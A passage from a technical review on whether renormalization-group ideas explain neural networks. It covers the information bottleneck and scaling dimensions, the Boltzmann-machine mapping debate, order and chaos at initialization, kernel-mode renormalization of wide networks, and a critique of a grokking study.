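The row of spins is the simplest case, a cylinder with a circumference of one. Its transfer matrix has entries 0.9 and 0.1 and eigenvalues 1 and 0.8. The number r_v is the value of the last spin.

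Substituting this distribution into the bottleneck equations gives the best encoder when the buffer is wide:

p(h|v) ∝ p(h) exp(βε² r_v ⟨r_v⟩_h),

where ⟨r_v⟩_h is the average of r_v over the blocks that receive the description h. The encoder depends on the block only through r_v. In the Ising model, r_v reflects the magnetization of the ring at the block's edge.

The description carries no information until β reaches 1/ε². Wu and Fischer's rule gives the same threshold. Just past it, the encoder is still mostly random. If H has two values, the dependence of H on r_v grows as the square root of the distance from the threshold. In the row of spins, when β is 1% above the threshold, the encoder copies the last spin only about 59% of the time.

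Scaling dimensions come in at the last step. At the critical temperature, conformal field theory, which describes systems that look the same at every scale, gives λ₁/λ₀ = exp(−2πΔ/L) for large L. The threshold is therefore

1/β = exp(−4πΔL_B/L),

where Δ is the lowest scaling dimension of any operator in the theory. If L_B = L, magnetization, with Δ = 1/8, gives 1/β = 0.208, or β = 4.8. Putting in Δ = 1 for the energy gives about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶, or a β of about 287,000. The formula strictly applies only to the leading operator, so the second figure shows what the threshold would be if the magnetization were not there. A small difference in scaling dimension thus makes a very large difference to information at a distance, and a wider buffer makes it larger still.

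### A check on nine steps of buffer

Gordon and colleagues tested the prediction on the smallest useful case, an Ising cylinder three spins around at the critical temperature. V had two rings, E had one, and L_B was 9. They calculated the joint distribution of V and E exactly and ran the iterative bottleneck algorithm on it while increasing β. Just past the threshold, the algorithm tended to stay at the uninformative solution and then jump, so they also ran it while decreasing β from higher values.

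The first informative encoder appeared between β = 146.33999 and 146.34999, and the theory predicts 146.34458. The encoder also depended on the magnetization of the edge ring, as predicted. The predicted β comes from the exact eigenvalues of the three-spin transfer matrix. The formula with Δ = 1/8 would give about 111, because three spins are too few for the large-L approximation. So the test confirms the transfer-matrix part of the argument very precisely, but doesn't test the translation into scaling dimensions.

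The high threshold also means that V carries hardly any information about E. For small ε, it carries about ε²/(2 ln 2) bits, or 0.005 bits here. A wide buffer selects the leading operator more cleanly but leaves a weaker signal, so anyone without the exact distribution needs more samples.

### What the proof assumes

The assumptions enter at different points, and some matter only for interpreting the result.

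| Assumption | What the proof uses it for |
|---|---|
| The interactions have a short range | Writing the distribution with a transfer matrix, so that V affects E only through the ring at its edge |
| Every ring interacts with the next in the same way | Describing the whole buffer by a power of one matrix |
| One operator has a lower scaling dimension than all others | Reducing V to a single number, r_v |
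| The buffer is much longer than the circumference | Dropping the other eigenvectors and the higher powers of ε |
| Conformal field theory describes the system | Translating eigenvalues into scaling dimensions when L is large |

The encoder formula and the threshold 1/ε² still hold without conformal field theory. They then select the pattern whose correlations extend furthest along the cylinder, whether or not it has a scaling dimension. But the argument does require short-range interactions, because if V could affect E directly, no power of a transfer matrix would describe the connection between them. Attention in a transformer creates such direct links between distant tokens.

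Even when all the assumptions hold, the two definitions are equivalent only in how they rank operators. In two dimensions, renormalization also classifies operators as relevant if Δ is below 2 and irrelevant if Δ is above 2. The bottleneck does not provide this dividing line, since nothing special happens to its threshold at Δ = 2.

The bottleneck also selects variables to record, whereas physicists use renormalization to find which couplings a theory needs. Dangerously irrelevant couplings show the difference. At the Gaussian fixed point in five dimensions, the field φ has Δ = 3/2 and φ⁴ has Δ = 6. A ranking by scaling dimension therefore puts φ⁴ far behind φ, but deleting the φ⁴ coupling makes the magnetization infinite.

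### Symmetries and the size of the description

In principle, a researcher could also use the best encoder to find out which symmetry transformations are physically meaningful. Suppose we replace every Ising spin by the product of two auxiliary spins. Flipping both auxiliary spins at a site doesn't change their product, so it has no effect on the physics. Gordon and colleagues show that the encoder ignores these flips and responds only to the magnetization of the products. Flipping all the original Ising spins swaps the two values of H.

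They prove that, just past the first threshold, the encoder respects the symmetries of the data if H has enough values, and they conjecture that this holds for every β. If H has too few values, the encoder can break a symmetry. In their example, V and E each have four equally likely values arranged in a circle, and E equals V or one of the next two values, each with probability one third. This rule is the same at every point on the circle, so no value is special. A binary H that groups the values two and two carries about 0.08 bits about E. Singling out one value and grouping the other three carries 0.12 bits, so the best binary H breaks the symmetry. Real-space mutual information fixes the number of values in advance, so users of that method should check whether a surprising distinction remains when H has more values.

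### The Gaussian case, with any relevance variable

Kline and Palmer approached the connection from the other side, starting with the bottleneck for Gaussian variables. When one optimal encoder feeds another, their values of

b = β/(β − 1)

multiply, like block widths in renormalization. Two encoders at β = 5, for example, have b = 1.25 each and 1.5625 together. When there is no compression, b = 1, and it grows without limit as β falls towards 1. No distances enter this definition.

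They then worked out an example with a continuous field driven by a random source, and took the source as Y. If the source is equally strong at all wavelengths, a wave with wavenumber q (2π divided by its wavelength) enters the description at

β = 1 + (t + q²)/η,

where η is the strength of the source and t is again the distance from the critical point. With t = 0 and η = 1, a long wave with q = 0.1 enters at β = 1.01, and a short one with q = 3 enters at β = 10. The bottleneck therefore keeps long waves first, as ordinary renormalization does. It fades waves in gradually, and its cutoff equals the Litim regulator, a function that physicists widely use for gradual cutoffs, multiplied by (t + q²)/(t + q² + η).

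With a different source, whose strength grows in proportion to (t + q²)², short waves enter first. Other sources select patterns that aren't waves. Long wavelengths count as relevant only if they predict Y best, which is why Gordon and colleagues needed a distant environment to recover the usual ranking.

Kline and Palmer's result applies only to Gaussian variables, and strictly only to a finite number of them. Gaussian theories also lack the unusual exponents, such as 15/8, that make the Ising fixed point interesting. Kline and Palmer's construction has no rescaling step, because restoring a finite system to its original size would mean adding new variables. So although b measures how strongly an encoder compresses, it doesn't give the growth rates of couplings.

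## Whether successive layers act as renormalization steps

A deep network applies similar operations in layer after layer, much as a physicist repeats a renormalization step. If each layer performed such a step, we could rank features by how fast they grow with depth, without choosing a relevance variable. Mehta and Schwab (2014) make the best-known argument that some networks do this in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*.

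### What the exact mapping covers

Their networks are stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines. Each machine has a visible layer v, which holds the data, and a hidden layer h. Every unit is either −1 or 1, and links connect only units in different layers. The probability of a joint state is proportional to e^(−U(v,h)), where the energy U is a weighted sum over units and links. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data's distribution and the machine's distribution over v. The hidden layer then supplies the data for the next machine.

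The physicist Leo Kadanoff's variational renormalization also adds hidden spins. For a magnet with energy E(v), a function T(v,h) couples the new spins to the old ones, and the new energy E′ follows from

e^(−E′(h)) = Σ e^(T(v,h) − E(v)),

where the sum runs over v. This is the usual coarse-graining formula with e^T in place of the rule p(h|v). Mehta and Schwab set

T(v,h) = E(v) − U(v,h).

E(v) then cancels, and E′ is exactly the energy that describes the machine's hidden layer.

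The word "exact" refers to this substitution, which works for any Boltzmann machine with any weights because it defines T in terms of U. e^T is a genuine rule only if it sums to 1 over h for every v. Mehta and Schwab show that the machine reproduces the data's distribution perfectly when this trace condition holds. In practice, both methods satisfy the condition only approximately. Kadanoff's method minimizes the change in free energy (minus the log of the partition function), while the machine's training minimizes the divergence.

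The mapping doesn't require hidden units to summarize blocks of neighbouring spins or E′ to contain the same kinds of interaction as E, and it includes no rescaling. All three features are present in one example, a network for the row of spins in which each layer keeps every second spin of the layer below. Its couplings shrink from layer to layer as they do under renormalization. But Mehta and Schwab worked out its weights from the known flow, so the example shows that a network can carry out renormalization but doesn't show that training produces such a network.

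### An objection, a reply and what remains

Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, objected that a coarse-graining can preserve the free energy and still get the data's distribution wrong. A single fair spin illustrates their counterexample. Its two states have weight 1 each, so its partition function is 2. Suppose we add an independent, fair hidden spin and give each joint state a weight of 0.9 if the visible spin is up and 0.1 if it is down. The four weights still add up to 2, so the free energy is the same, but the visible spin is now up 90% of the time.

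In their *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"* (2016), Schwab and Mehta replied that this example breaks the trace condition. The condition requires e^T to sum to 1, but here it sums to 1.8 when the visible spin is up and 0.2 when it is down. The trace condition implies equal free energies, but the reverse is not true, and they attributed the "if and only if" in their original paper to a typo. They also agreed that preserving the free energy is not enough. Kadanoff and colleagues had warned in 1976 that a good approximation to the free energy need not give accurate derivatives, which physicists usually measure.

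The reply deals with the counterexample, but Lin and Tegmark also objected that the trace condition is too weak. Any rule p(h|v) satisfies it, because probabilities add up to 1. Two systems that don't interact also satisfy it. By that standard, Lin and Tegmark wrote, one could claim that "a cat in a thermal bath is a renormalized dog". In *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (2019), de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng constructed examples that satisfy Mehta and Schwab's equations but perform no renormalization. They judge that Mehta and Schwab's argument shows only that some aspects of the machines' learning are consistent with renormalization.

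Lin and Tegmark argued more broadly that renormalization requires a choice of what matters, such as the magnetization, while a network that learns without labels is not given one. They therefore classed renormalization with supervised learning. The final version of their paper, with David Rolnick as a third author, omits both the counterexample and the response to the reply. The broader argument seems right, except that the choice need not come from labels, since in real-space mutual information it comes from the distant spins.

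### Why a good model of the data can miss the relevant operators

Mehta and Schwab also trained a stack of machines on snapshots of a 40 by 40 Ising grid at a temperature about 8% above the critical point. The layers had 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units. After training, each hidden unit was linked mainly to a compact patch of spins, and the patches grew from layer to layer, as blocks do under renormalization. The 25 units in the top layer were enough to reconstruct the rough pattern of a snapshot.

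The network's design did not specify which spins were neighbours, so the patches are a real finding. But training included a penalty that kept most weights near zero, and a unit with few links models the data best when they go to strongly correlated spins, which in this model are neighbours. The patches therefore don't distinguish renormalization from any other sparse model of the data. A better test, which Mehta and Schwab did not do, would be to measure the temperature of the hidden layers. At the input's temperature, correlations extend over about 7.5 sites. Three renormalization steps with blocks of side 2 would reduce this to about one block, so the top layer should look much hotter than the input.

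There is also a general reason to doubt that this kind of training finds relevant operators. The visible units of a restricted Boltzmann machine have no links to each other, so they are independent once h is known. To model the data well, the hidden layer has to account for every correlation among the visible units, including the short-range ones that renormalization is supposed to remove. Short-range correlations usually contribute the most to the divergence. If two bits always agree, treating them as independent adds one bit per sample to the divergence. In the row of spins, the total information that crosses a buffer of nine spins is 0.008 bits. A machine with few hidden units therefore gains over a hundred times more by modelling one pair of matching bits than it could gain from everything that survives at that distance.

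This fits the dimer test by Koch-Janusz and Ringel, in which a small Boltzmann machine learned only the noisy pairs. They report that the patterns learned by minimizing the divergence were orthogonal to those that maximized information about distant variables, and conclude that standard Boltzmann machines do not generally perform renormalization. The Ising model is a poor test for this difference because the average of a small patch is both a good summary of short-range structure and the variable that matters at long range.

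### A flow that runs the wrong way

A trained machine can also generate its own flow. In *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow*, Iso, Shiba and Yokoo (2018) sampled hidden units from a snapshot, sampled a new snapshot from those hidden units, and repeated this up to 1,000 times. Their data were 10 by 10 Ising grids at 25 temperatures from 0 to 6, in units where the critical temperature is 2.27. They trained a separate network on labelled snapshots to measure the temperature of the reconstructions.

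| Training temperatures | Hidden units | Where the reconstructions end up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 16 to 100 | Near the critical temperature |
| 0 to 6 | 225 or 400 | High temperature |
| 4 to 6 | 64 or 225 | High temperature |
| 0 only | 64 or 225 | Low temperature |

When a network with 64 hidden units was trained on the full range of temperatures, snapshots that started at temperature 0 reached the critical region within several rounds, and those that started at temperature 6 took about 50 rounds. Renormalization, by contrast, drives a magnet away from the critical temperature.

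The comparison was probably never fair. Each round returns to a full grid of 100 spins, so the grid is no coarser at the end than at the start. Alternating between the layers is a standard way to sample from a Boltzmann machine, and with enough rounds it always converges to the machine's own distribution, whatever the starting point. That distribution depends on what the machine has learned, as the last two rows of the table suggest.

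It is still surprising that training on all temperatures produces snapshots that look critical instead of a mixture of hot and cold ones. This happened even when Iso and colleagues left out the training data at temperatures 2.25 and 2.5. They conjecture that critical snapshots are stable because they contain clusters of every size and so combine features from all the other temperatures. They also suggest that machines with more hidden units than spins learn too much of the noise that dominates hot snapshots.

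The temperature readings can't show whether the reconstructions are truly critical, because the measuring network assigns every pattern one of 25 Ising temperatures, even a pattern that no Ising magnet would produce. De Mello Koch and colleagues used a more sensitive test, based on how correlations fall with distance at the critical point. The machine's patterns agreed with renormalization at the largest scales but differed from it at smaller ones. When they compared a single layer with a single renormalization step, they found patterns typical of renormalization in the correlations between visible and hidden units, but the temperature did not change from layer to layer in the way renormalization predicts.

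### Order and chaos before training

A separate analogy concerns ordinary networks with random weights, and here the flow with depth is well defined. Ben Poole and colleagues worked out much of the theory in 2016. Suppose we feed two inputs to a wide, fully connected network and track the correlation c between the numbers that they produce in each layer, before the activation function φ. If these numbers have a steady variance q, the correlation c′ in the next layer is given by

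q c′ = w⟨φ(a)φ(b)⟩ + s.

Here w is the variance of the weights multiplied by the width of the layer, s is the variance of the biases (the constants that each neuron adds), and the average is over Gaussian variables a and b with variance q and correlation c. Identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 is a fixed point. Near it, each layer multiplies the difference 1 − c by

χ = w⟨φ′(a)²⟩.

If χ is less than 1, the network is in the ordered phase and similar inputs become more similar with depth. If χ is greater than 1, the network is in the chaotic phase and they become less similar. With s = 0.1 and an activation function close to tanh, the boundary between the phases is at about w = 1.9. The table shows one network on each side of it.

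| Layers | Correlation of two unrelated inputs, w = 1 (χ = 0.71) | Correlation of two nearly identical inputs, w = 4 (χ = 1.36) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.47 |

In renormalization terms, a small difference between inputs is irrelevant at the fixed point c = 1 in the ordered phase and relevant there in the chaotic phase. Inputs stay distinguishable through many layers without being scrambled only near the boundary between the two phases. A network is hard to train if it maps different inputs to nearly the same output. Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues reported in 2016 that random networks trained well only if their depth was within a few multiples of the number of layers over which differences between inputs survive.

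Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin extended the theory to networks of finite width in their book *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*. They found that, at the boundary, departures from Gaussian statistics grow in proportion to depth divided by width. These departures are relevant in the sense that they start small and accumulate with depth. Kevin Grosvenor and Ro Jefferson described random networks as a quantum field theory and used the same ratio to correct the calculated depth that signals can reach.

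The analogy with renormalization is loose. Renormalization changes a magnet's temperature, but the corresponding quantity in the network, the weight variance w, is the same in every layer, and only the statistics of the activations change from layer to layer. The formula also depends on the inputs only through their correlation. If changing a picture's background alters the correlation as much as changing the object in it, both differences grow or shrink at the same rate, so χ can't rank details of the input by relevance.

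More importantly, the theory averages over weights drawn independently for each layer. Training makes the weights depend on the data and on each other, so no single formula then maps each layer's statistics to the next layer's. The order and chaos calculation therefore describes the network at initialization. Applying renormalization to a trained wide network requires a different construction, based on its kernel modes.

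### A recent case against a checklist

Growth with depth can define relevance only if a scale increases from each layer to the next, a rescaling makes the layers comparable, the theory has the same form in every layer, and there is a fixed point near which to calculate growth rates.

Gong and Xia (2026), in *Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family*, make a recent case that trained, fully connected networks are equivalent to renormalization. Their data follow a distribution proportional to

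exp(−Σ θᵣ|x|^(2r)),

where the sum runs over r and the θᵣ are positive parameters. They describe the activations of the last hidden layer by an energy of the same form, with parameters of its own. Their theorem states that, as training by simulated annealing continues, these parameters approach the fixed point of the θᵣ under renormalization.

| Requirement | Boltzmann machines trained on Ising data | Random wide networks | Gong and Xia's trained networks |
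|---|---|---|---|
| Scale that grows with depth | Patches of spins widen | None in the input | None; the scale belongs to the data |
| Rescaling between layers | Implicit, with a quarter as many units each time | Weight variance is divided by width | None |
| Same form in each layer | Unknown | Gaussian, with corrections that grow with depth | Imposed on the last hidden layer only |
| Fixed point | None identified | c = 1, among others | Assumed, and approached during training |

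The limit in the theorem is over training time, so it doesn't show that a layer transforms the one before it as a renormalization step transforms a magnet. The theorem also assumes that the fixed point exists and that the correlations of the network's output stay the same throughout training, both of which a test of the analogy would need to establish. The energy for the last hidden layer is part of the framework, and Gong and Xia did not fit it to measured activations.

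The data distribution depends only on the length of x, so all directions are equivalent and no two input variables are closer to each other than any other two. The data therefore have no spatial structure to coarse-grain. The theorem's limit depends on the inputs but not on the labels, so two networks trained on the same images for different tasks would approach the same fixed point. That fixed point therefore can't be used to identify the features that either task needs.

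Their earlier result for the one-dimensional Ising model has a similar weakness. The coupling for the last hidden layer tends to zero, which matches the model's stable fixed point. But the spins are independent at that fixed point, and a coupling of zero does not show which features of the input the network has kept.

Some researchers use the analogy only to guide design, which requires much less of it. Yang, Xie and Yang (2022), in *Exploring explicit coarse-grained structure in artificial neural networks*, built an image classifier whose layers merge each two-by-two cluster of values into one, using sums and products in place of the usual activation functions. They explicitly set aside flows and fixed points. The network classified about 99.2% of MNIST digits and 71.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Replacing the merging steps with ordinary linear filters lowered accuracy by about 7.3% on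 MNIST and 30% on CIFAR-10. But the products were the network's only nonlinear operations, so the drop shows mainly that it needed some nonlinearity.

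## Relevant and irrelevant perturbations of trained wide networks

We can apply renormalization to a trained network by treating the whole network as one random function of its input, splitting that function into patterns, and removing the patterns that the training data can't determine. This approach doesn't require treating the layers as renormalization steps. The theory is simplest for very wide networks.

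### Why wide networks stay Gaussian after training

The output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum of contributions from its N hidden neurons. When the weights are random and N is very large, the central limit theorem implies that the outputs for any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, as Erbin, Lahoche and Ousmane Samary (2022) explain in *Non-perturbative renormalization for the neural network-QFT correspondence*. Such a random function is called a Gaussian process. Its kernel K(x,x′) is the covariance between the outputs for inputs x and x′, and it measures how similarly the network responds to them.

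Training can leave the distribution Gaussian. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, consider gradient training with weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, and with random noise of strength κ. After enough training, the weights θ have a probability proportional to

exp(−L/κ − |θ|²/2g),

where L is half the sum of squared errors on the training examples and g sets how far weight decay lets the weights spread. Without the first term, this is a random network, and so a Gaussian process if the network is very wide. The first term multiplies the probability of each function by a factor that is also Gaussian in the outputs, because the errors are squared. The product of two Gaussians is Gaussian, so the trained networks form a Gaussian process too.

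### Kernel modes and what the data can determine

The kernel modes are the eigenfunctions φ_k of the kernel, computed over the distribution of inputs and numbered in decreasing order of their eigenvalues λ_k. The network's function is a sum of these modes with coefficients f_k. Before training, the coefficients are independent, with mean zero and variance λ_k.

Suppose the target function has coefficients y_k. In effect, P training examples measure each y_k with an error variance of κ/P, while the untrained network "expects" zero with a variance of λ_k. Weighting the two by their inverse variances gives the average coefficient after training:

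f_k = y_k λ_k/(λ_k + κ/P).

This formula gives an average over training sets and is accurate when the noise is strong. For example, let λ_k = k⁻², κ = 1 and P = 10,000. The last column gives the information that the data provide about the coefficient, ½ log₂(1 + λ_k P/κ).

| Mode k | Eigenvalue | Fraction learned | Information from the data, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 99% | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 50% | 0.5 |
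| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 1% | 0.007 |

The network learns the modes below mode 100 and mostly ignores those above it. With 100 times as many examples, this threshold would move to mode 1,000. The mode number is therefore a scale, much like wavenumber in a magnet, and the amount of data determines where on that scale learning stops.

The fraction of each mode that the network learns doesn't depend on the target, so two tasks with the same inputs, network design, noise and number of examples have the same ranking of modes, even if their targets depend on different modes. The ranking reflects how easily the network can learn each pattern, whereas the information bottleneck ranks patterns by how much information they give about a chosen output.

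### Unlearnable modes act as noise

Howard, Jefferson, Maiti and Ringel (2024) coarse-grain this theory in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* by removing the modes with the smallest eigenvalues, a few at a time. They average over the removed coefficients instead of setting them to zero, then calculate how this changes the theory of the remaining modes.

In the simplest case, the removed modes are statistically independent of the others over the distribution of inputs. At any given input they then add a random amount to the output, which the remaining modes can't distinguish from noise. The effective noise becomes

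κ′ = κ + Σ λ_k,

where the sum runs over the removed modes. They stop at the first learnable mode, so the data set the end of the flow.

In the example above, removing every mode beyond 100 raises the noise from 1 to only about 1.01. The correction matters much more when there is no noise initially. The modes beyond k then add an effective noise of about 1/k, so the threshold condition, λ_k = κ′/P, gives k = P. With 10,000 examples, the network learns about 10,000 modes instead of 100. If the squared coefficients of the target also fall as k⁻², doubling the data halves the remaining error, whereas with κ = 1 it reduces the error by only 29%. Howard, Jefferson and colleagues present this argument as heuristic because it uses the strong-noise formula at the edge of its range, but it gives the same exponent as an earlier calculation by a different method.

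If the removed modes are not independent of the remaining ones, the effective noise varies from input to input. One test case has a single Gaussian input x and a kernel with just two modes, x and x² − 1. The target, x⁵ − 10x³ + 15x, has no component along either mode, so the formula for the fraction learned predicts an average output of zero. But removing the barely learnable mode x² − 1 adds more noise at inputs far from zero, so those inputs count for less. With this weighting, the target overlaps with x, and the theory predicts a small negative slope. Regressions on many simulated sets of 100 points showed this slope, and it nearly vanished when the eigenvalue of x² − 1 was zero.

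The effect is small, but because of it, a mode that the network hardly learns can still influence the output. Deleting such a mode differs from averaging over it. This is a milder version of the problem with dangerously irrelevant couplings.

This procedure separates learnable modes from unlearnable ones, but it has no rescaling step, so it doesn't assign growth rates to the terms of the theory.

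### A rescaling step from power laws

Greenspan and colleagues point out that all quantities in a network are dimensionless, so there are no units of length to rescale, and they describe the principle that should replace them as unknown. Peraza Coppola and colleagues propose one for data with power-law statistics. They assume that

λ_k ∝ k^−(1+α) and y_k² ∝ k^−(1+q),

where α describes the kernel and q the target. Many real datasets have kernel eigenvalues that roughly follow such a law. A power law keeps its form when k is multiplied by a constant, which makes the theories before and after a step comparable.

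1. Start with Λ modes and remove those above Λ/b.
2. Relabel each remaining mode k as bk, so that the highest label is Λ again.
3. Rescale the coefficients so that the kernel's term in the theory keeps its form.

In the running example, α = 1. Suppose there are 1,000 modes and a step removes the upper half. Mode 100, which is at the threshold, becomes mode 200. P/κ must rise from 10,000 to 40,000 for the threshold formula to keep holding, so it is a relevant coupling with exponent 1 + α = 2. The fixed point is a Gaussian process with P/κ = 0, where there are no data to learn from.

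They then add a small departure from Gaussian behaviour, which can come from a network's finite width or from a fourth-power term in the loss. Its form is

PU[Σ(f_k − y_k)²]²,

where U is its strength. It comes from the average fourth power of the error over all inputs. For the modes they consider, this is about three times the square of the average squared error, as it would be for a Gaussian variable.

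The network's quartic term couples the error at each input to the errors at all other inputs, and couples every mode equally to every other, whereas a magnet's quartic term involves only the field at a single point. Erbin and colleagues, who study untrained networks, also warn that input data may have no natural notion of locality. They use the resolution of the data as their scale and show that changing the spread of the random weights can also act as a renormalization flow.

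### Why one exponent becomes an interval

In an ordinary theory, power counting gives each coupling one exponent, which for U would be 2q when q = 1 + α. But the quartic term pairs errors from the same discrete mode, and a pair can contribute in two ways.

The average error changes smoothly from one mode to the next, while random fluctuations in different modes are independent. The sum of b neighbouring average errors is about b times one of them, so its square is about b² times as large. Summing b independent fluctuations multiplies their variance by only b, so their contribution grows more slowly by one factor of b. This rough argument gives the right difference between the exponents.

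A calculation that uses the quartic term n times can lose between zero and n such factors. No single exponent covers all these cases, so Peraza Coppola and colleagues assign U a scaling interval:

[2q − 1, 2q].

In the running example, q = 2, so the interval runs from 3 to 4. Halving the number of modes multiplies the quartic term's contributions by between 8 and 16.

A term is strictly relevant if its interval of exponents lies entirely above zero and strictly irrelevant if the interval lies entirely below. If the interval includes zero, some contributions grow and others shrink. An interaction with three pairs of errors has an interval of width 2, while one that never pairs errors from the same mode has a single exponent.

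Almost every term is relevant by this rule. A term can be irrelevant only if it contains inverse powers of the eigenvalues, which give extra weight to the modes that are hardest to learn. The classification therefore doesn't provide a short list of relevant terms like the two relevant couplings of the Ising model.

### More data means fewer steps

The theory nevertheless predicts that different networks become more alike with more data. The flow starts at the highest mode and stops at the learnability threshold. More data raise the threshold, so the flow removes fewer modes and the quartic term grows less.

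Suppose there are 10,000 modes and κ = 1. The last two columns show how much U grows by the time the flow stops.

| Examples | Threshold mode | Total b | Growth of U, exponent 3 | Growth of U, exponent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The quartic term also contains a factor of P, which is 100 times larger in the second row. Overall, the term is 10 to 100 times weaker at the threshold with the larger dataset. Two networks that start with different values of U approach the same Gaussian process as P increases. Peraza Coppola and colleagues compare this to asymptotic freedom in particle physics, where interactions fade at high energies.

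The quartic term is relevant because it grows as we remove modes that are hard to learn. For the same reason, it matters less as the dataset grows, so the word "relevant" can mislead. Anyone who uses the classification to simplify a network has to state whether they mean relevant as modes are removed or as data is added.

### Numerical tests and limits

Peraza Coppola and colleagues tested their equations against simulations of noisy training with α = 0.2, q = 0.3 and U = 0.05. The equations predicted the average error and the variance in each mode better than both the Gaussian theory and a simple first-order correction. The remaining differences were largest at intermediate modes, near the threshold.

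In another test, they used the flow to adjust κ and U so that a system trained on 500 examples would behave like one trained on 1,000. The average errors in the modes that the two systems shared then agreed closely. They call this an artificial form of hyperparameter transfer, which means choosing settings for a large model from experiments on a small one, and say that it relied heavily on strong regularization.

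These tests support the flow equations but don't directly test the interval [2q − 1, 2q]. That interval was derived for q = 1 + α, which would be 1.2 here. At q = 0.3, the target and the fluctuations rescale differently, so the equations include an extra factor.

The approach to Gaussian behaviour can also be very slow. With these exponents, the largest part of the predicted error falls as P^(−0.17), and the slowest-decaying correction from U falls as P^(−0.33). The correction's share of the error therefore falls as P^(−1/6), and halving that share takes 64 times as much data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues warn that the corrections may be significant at any realistic dataset size.

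They established only the Gaussian fixed point and found no counterpart to the Wilson–Fisher fixed point, which has nonzero interactions and governs many magnets below four dimensions. Their flow equations depend explicitly on how many modes have already been removed, because the spacing between discrete modes sets a fixed scale. Couplings that are stationary at one stage are therefore not stationary at the next.

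The theory assumes wide networks, weak departures from Gaussian behaviour and strong noise. It also averages over training sets in a way that makes training error and test error identical, so it can't describe overfitting. Peraza Coppola and colleagues leave a quantitative comparison with the scaling laws of real-world networks to future work.

The most serious limitation for interpretability is that the modes are fixed before training. Greenspan and colleagues distinguish kernel rescaling, in which training changes only the kernel's overall size, from kernel adaptation, in which training changes the kernel's shape to suit the data. If the shape changes, the modes change too, and a ranking computed from the untrained network may no longer apply. One remedy is to compute a kernel from the trained network and discard its weakest modes, but researchers don't yet know how these modes relate to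 the features that sparse autoencoders find. A mode is also a function of the input, not a part of the network, so showing that a mode is irrelevant doesn't identify any neurons to remove.

### Merging neurons during grokking

Chen, Wang and colleagues applied renormalization to the neurons themselves in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (October 2026). They studied grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly.

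The network has one hidden layer of 500 neurons and learns to add two numbers modulo 97 from half of all possible pairs. Across 30 training runs with different random seeds, average test accuracy rose fastest at epoch 145, and every run reached 99% between epochs 170 and 182.

Neurons have no natural positions, so Chen and colleagues assigned them positions based on how strongly they were coupled. They defined the coupling between two neurons as the second derivative of the loss with respect to the neurons' squared weight norms. It is large if the neurons respond to the same inputs and have similar output weights. They then used a standard method from graph theory to arrange the neurons in a line, with strongly coupled neurons close together. The closest 2.5% of pairs had couplings 2.1 times as strong as the most distant 2.5%, while a random order showed no such trend. This locality is weak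 compared with that of a magnet whose spins interact only with their neighbours. Because the method looks for an order in which coupling falls with distance, a fairer control would apply it to couplings with no real structure.

The renormalization step merges adjacent neurons into 250 blocks and adds up the four couplings between each pair of blocks. Chen and colleagues summarized the couplings before and after the step by two numbers, the average strengths between nearest and next-nearest neighbours. They measured these at 13 epochs and five levels of weight decay, then fitted a linear map with a constant term from the pair of numbers before the step to the pair after it.

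The map's eigenvalues are 1.57 and −1.62. Both have absolute values above 1, so Chen and colleagues classify both directions as relevant. They associate these directions with weight decay and training time. From the eigenvalues they calculate five critical exponents, which differ by 1% to 10% from values they estimate directly from the training runs.

### Has the study found a fixed point?

Chen and colleagues don't report any couplings that the step leaves unchanged. They fitted the map around epoch 145 because accuracy was rising fastest there, which doesn't imply that the couplings were stationary at that epoch.

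The fitted eigenvalues are also hard to reconcile with a fixed point. If every coupling between neurons doubles, the order of the neurons stays the same and every coupling between blocks doubles too. The method assumes that the two averages before the step determine their values after it. If so, the step would preserve a uniform change in coupling strength at any fixed point with nonzero couplings, and one eigenvalue would have to be exactly 1, but the fitted values are 1.57 and −1.62.

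Whether the two directions grow depends on a convention. Chen and colleagues describe each block by the average squared norm of its two neurons, so they add the four couplings. If they had used the total squared norm, the block couplings would be a quarter as large, the eigenvalues would be 0.39 and −0.40, and both directions would count as irrelevant. The same problem arose earlier with averages of random numbers, where the mean was relevant only after a suitable rescaling. Physicists choose the rescaling so that a fixed point exists, but that criterion can't be used here because there is no fixed point.

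The data also constrain the map only weakly. The fit includes 65 combinations of epoch and weight decay, but it gives a weight of 1 to the central one, 0.21 to its neighbours in epoch and 0.05 to its neighbours in weight decay. By a standard formula for weighted data, this is equivalent to about 2.3 equally weighted points, fewer than the three numbers to fit in each of the map's two rows. A small penalty on large entries keeps the fit stable, but a different choice of weights could change the eigenvalues considerably.

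The agreement between the exponents is weaker evidence than five independent matches would be, because all five predictions come from two eigenvalues and an assumed dimension of one. The direct estimates also use different ranges of epochs, and one of them varies the modulus of the addition task instead of the number of neurons. If the variation in total squared norm between runs behaves like a magnet's susceptibility, it should peak at the transition, at epoch 145, but it peaks at epoch 118. It is also unsettled whether grokking resembles a critical point. In 2024 Noa Rubin and colleagues described it in a class of two-layer networks as a first-order transition, like the boiling of water.

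The lack of a shrinking direction also means that the analysis doesn't identify anything that can be dropped to simplify the network. A stronger test would fix the rescaling in advance, merge the neurons repeatedly, from 500 to 250 to 125 and so on, and measure more than two couplings at each stage. If networks at the transition approached the same couplings from different starting points, with most deviations shrinking, that would be good evidence for a fixed point.

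## Relevance as the distinguishability of parameter values

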